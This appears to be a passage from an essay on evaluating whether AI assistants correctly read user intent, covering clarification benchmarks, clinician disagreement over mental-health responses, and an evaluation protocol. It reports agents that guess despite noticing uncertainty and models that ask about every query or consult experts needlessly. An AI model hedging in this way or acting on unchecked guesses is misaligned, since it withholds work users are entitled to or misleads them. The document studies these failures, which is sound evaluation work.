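Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had full information, but 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On software tasks, its score fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 86% to 17% on database tasks and from 67% to 1% on software tasks. The models could do most of the tasks when they had the information, so the main problem was finding out what they didn't know.

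The pass rates make the problem look larger than it is, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. Recall, the share of gaps resolved, is more informative. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks and 35% in software tasks, while GPT-5.4 resolved 23% and 27%. These models date from early 2026. Trinh and colleagues show that training improves the skill and that the gains carry over from one kind of task to the other.

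Many of the gaps appear only once work has started. When Claude had the task description but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. An annotator who reads only the login message similarly lacks information that the assistant could find while working. The assistant might open the test file, see that it looks for a button the new page doesn't have, and realise the request has two sensible readings. A benchmark that allows questions only at the start would miss this ambiguity.

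Some of the agents that failed were confident in wrong beliefs and noticed no gap, some recognised their uncertainty and still made errors, and some asked broad questions that didn't help. An overall pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. An agent that never notices a gap needs to get better at reading requests, but one that notices and guesses anyway needs a reason to ask.

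Other results suggest that the number of questions is a poor measure of quality. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about vague instructions at similar rates differed substantially in how accurately they judged when to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on programming tasks often levelled off or got worse when models asked more questions. Its trained model did as well as GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Two other papers account for this in their scoring. *LHAW* (2026) reports the improvement per question, and *CONTRA* (2026) uses a precision measure that also counts questions about fully specified tasks, where no question is needed.

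Wen and colleagues studied research agents that wrote reports from incomplete questions. These reports met significantly fewer of the requirements in the original questions, but their cited sources supported their claims about as well as before. A grader who checked only the evidence would have missed the misreading and passed a well-sourced answer to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

Most of these benchmarks start with a complete request and remove something, so the intended answer is known. We therefore learn little from them about users who haven't decided what they want. In *HiL-Bench*, every gap prevents the agent from completing the task correctly, so the benefit of asking is large by design. Real requests leave out many details that the user would be happy for the assistant to choose.

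### Clinicians who disagree about the right response

Misreading intent can cause serious harm when a user is in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to the company's default model and how it tested them. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In automated tests, the new model scored 91% for suicide and self-harm, 92% for other mental health emergencies and 97% for emotional reliance.

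These figures measure different things, so they can all be right. The automated scores come from models applying OpenAI's written policies, and a grading model can apply a policy consistently even if clinicians dispute it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists what appear to be the same results for mental health and emotional reliance (0.926 and 0.976), and says the metric checks whether a response avoids disallowed content. That is a lower standard than giving the response a clinician would want, so a score of 92% doesn't mean a given clinician would approve of 92% of the responses.

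The 74% agreement figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians called a response desirable. Cohen's kappa would be 0.48 if they called half the responses desirable, but only 0.19 if they called 80% desirable. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but gives no kappa. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge model agreed with experts on 78–87% of a sample of counselling dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

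Jafari, Rust and colleagues later studied why clinicians disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), they had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, then interviewed the psychiatrists. Real differences between responses accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings, depending on the scale. One scale covered how well a response set out the limits of what an AI can offer. Of the 170 responses that one psychiatrist rated 4 on that scale, another rated 163 a 2. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The other accepted a response that suggested professional help and didn't present itself as therapy.

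An average of 3 would match nobody's opinion of such a response. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these disagreements reflect competing clinical philosophies, not measurement error, and that larger panels can't resolve them. The interviews support this for the scale about limits. But an evaluator could ask two narrower questions: whether the chatbot said it was an AI, and whether it suggested professional help. Both psychiatrists would probably agree on the answers, which would make the ratings usable even though their values still differed. Reliability can also be low because the responses were of similar quality. Three people are too few to show how common each outlook is.

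Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the researchers also polled a larger group, more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, who were just as divided, with an almost even split on safety, empathy and correctness. The researchers suggest modelling each clinical outlook separately and treating disagreement as a sign that a case needs human attention.

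OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that earlier messages can change the meaning of an ambiguous request. It reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in OpenAI's internal tests, but not how far clinicians agreed on what the safe response was. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark of realistic conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Other researchers can examine and relabel this benchmark, which they couldn't do with the internal tests.

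The AI research organisation Transluce published a large outside evaluation in August 2026. It covered 77 model versions and 14 behaviours, half with a well-understood effect on people in crisis and half with a less clear effect. Separating the two groups showed that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but were still willing to help with creative writing even when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide.

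A request like that is a contested item where some mistakes do much more harm than others. Most people who ask for such a story may simply want a story. But suppose an evaluator scores a right reading at 1, a wrong one at -50 and a gentle question at 0.7. By the formula given earlier, the break-even point is 99.4%, so the assistant should ask even if it is 95% sure that the user is writing fiction.

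### A protocol for contested requests

An evaluator who wants to know whether an assistant is trying to do what its users want could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the target.** For intent alignment, it is what the user wanted when the assistant acted. The evaluator should also decide in advance what each action is worth, including a question and each kind of mistake.
2. **Get first-party labels where possible.** Users should describe the outcome they want before they see the assistant's work, with "I haven't decided" as an option. People's accounts of their own wishes have limits, but asking early and plainly avoids some of them.
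3. **Collect several annotations and response sets.** Each annotator gives the most likely reading and any others they find reasonable. A random subset of requests should have at least ten annotators, so that the evaluator can see how people divide.
4. **Record the assistant's reading as well as its actions.** The evaluator asks for the reading in a separate run, then repeats some requests with the ambiguity removed.
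5. **Score clear and contested requests separately.** On clear requests, the main question is whether the assistant did what was asked. On contested ones, it is whether the assistant chose well between acting and asking.
6. **Report the human ceiling.** People see the same requests and choose between acting on a reading and asking, and the evaluator scores them with the same payoffs.

Separate scores can change the conclusion. In this invented result, 80% of the requests are clear.

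| | Assistant | People |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requests | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Contested requests | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| All requests | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The assistant nearly matches people on clear requests but does very badly on contested ones, so the bottom row could mislead a reader into thinking it is somewhat worse at everything. People score only 0.62 on contested requests, so a perfect score of 1 isn't a realistic target for an assistant with the same information. An assistant that can also inspect the project may reasonably score higher than people do.

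### Cost, privacy and hedging

The protocol needs more labels than a majority-vote benchmark, but not ten for every request. With 500 requests, an evaluator could collect three annotations for each and seven more for 150 of them, for a total of 2,550 labels instead of 5,000. Models can reduce the human work further. In *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025), several models labelled search clarifications, and people reviewed only the cases where the models were unsure or disagreed. This reduced human effort by between 24% and 45% without a considerable loss of quality.

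However, they measured quality against majority labels, and models can all be confident about a message that people read differently. The evaluator should therefore choose some of the 150 requests that get extra annotators without using models.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because first-party labels require users to let researchers see what they wrote. Users can choose which conversations to contribute, as the searchers in the study by Verberne and colleagues did with their queries. Developers can also recruit people to carry out realistic tasks in a test project that contains nothing private. For subjects such as suicide, Transluce used 157 simulated users, and made them more realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use the companies' chatbots. Simulated users can show how an assistant responds to a known intent, but not how often real people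 who write the same words mean something else, so simulation should supplement first-party labels wherever evaluators can get them.

The last objection is that rewarding questions will produce assistants that ask about everything to avoid being wrong. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models consulted an expert even when doing so was certain to lower their score. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models they had only prompted either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

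But evaluators can discourage hedging by including clear requests in the test, while still giving credit for questions. With the payoffs used here, asking about a clear request scores 0.24 less than acting, so an assistant that always asks scores below one that asks selectively. Evaluators have to choose the value of a question, and too high a value would favour hedging, so they can repeat the analysis with a range of values. For the login message, if a wrong act scores −2, asking is better as long as a question is worth more than −0.2. If a wrong act scores 0, a question has to be worth more than 0.6, so a modest change in how much the interruption bothers the user could change which choice is better.
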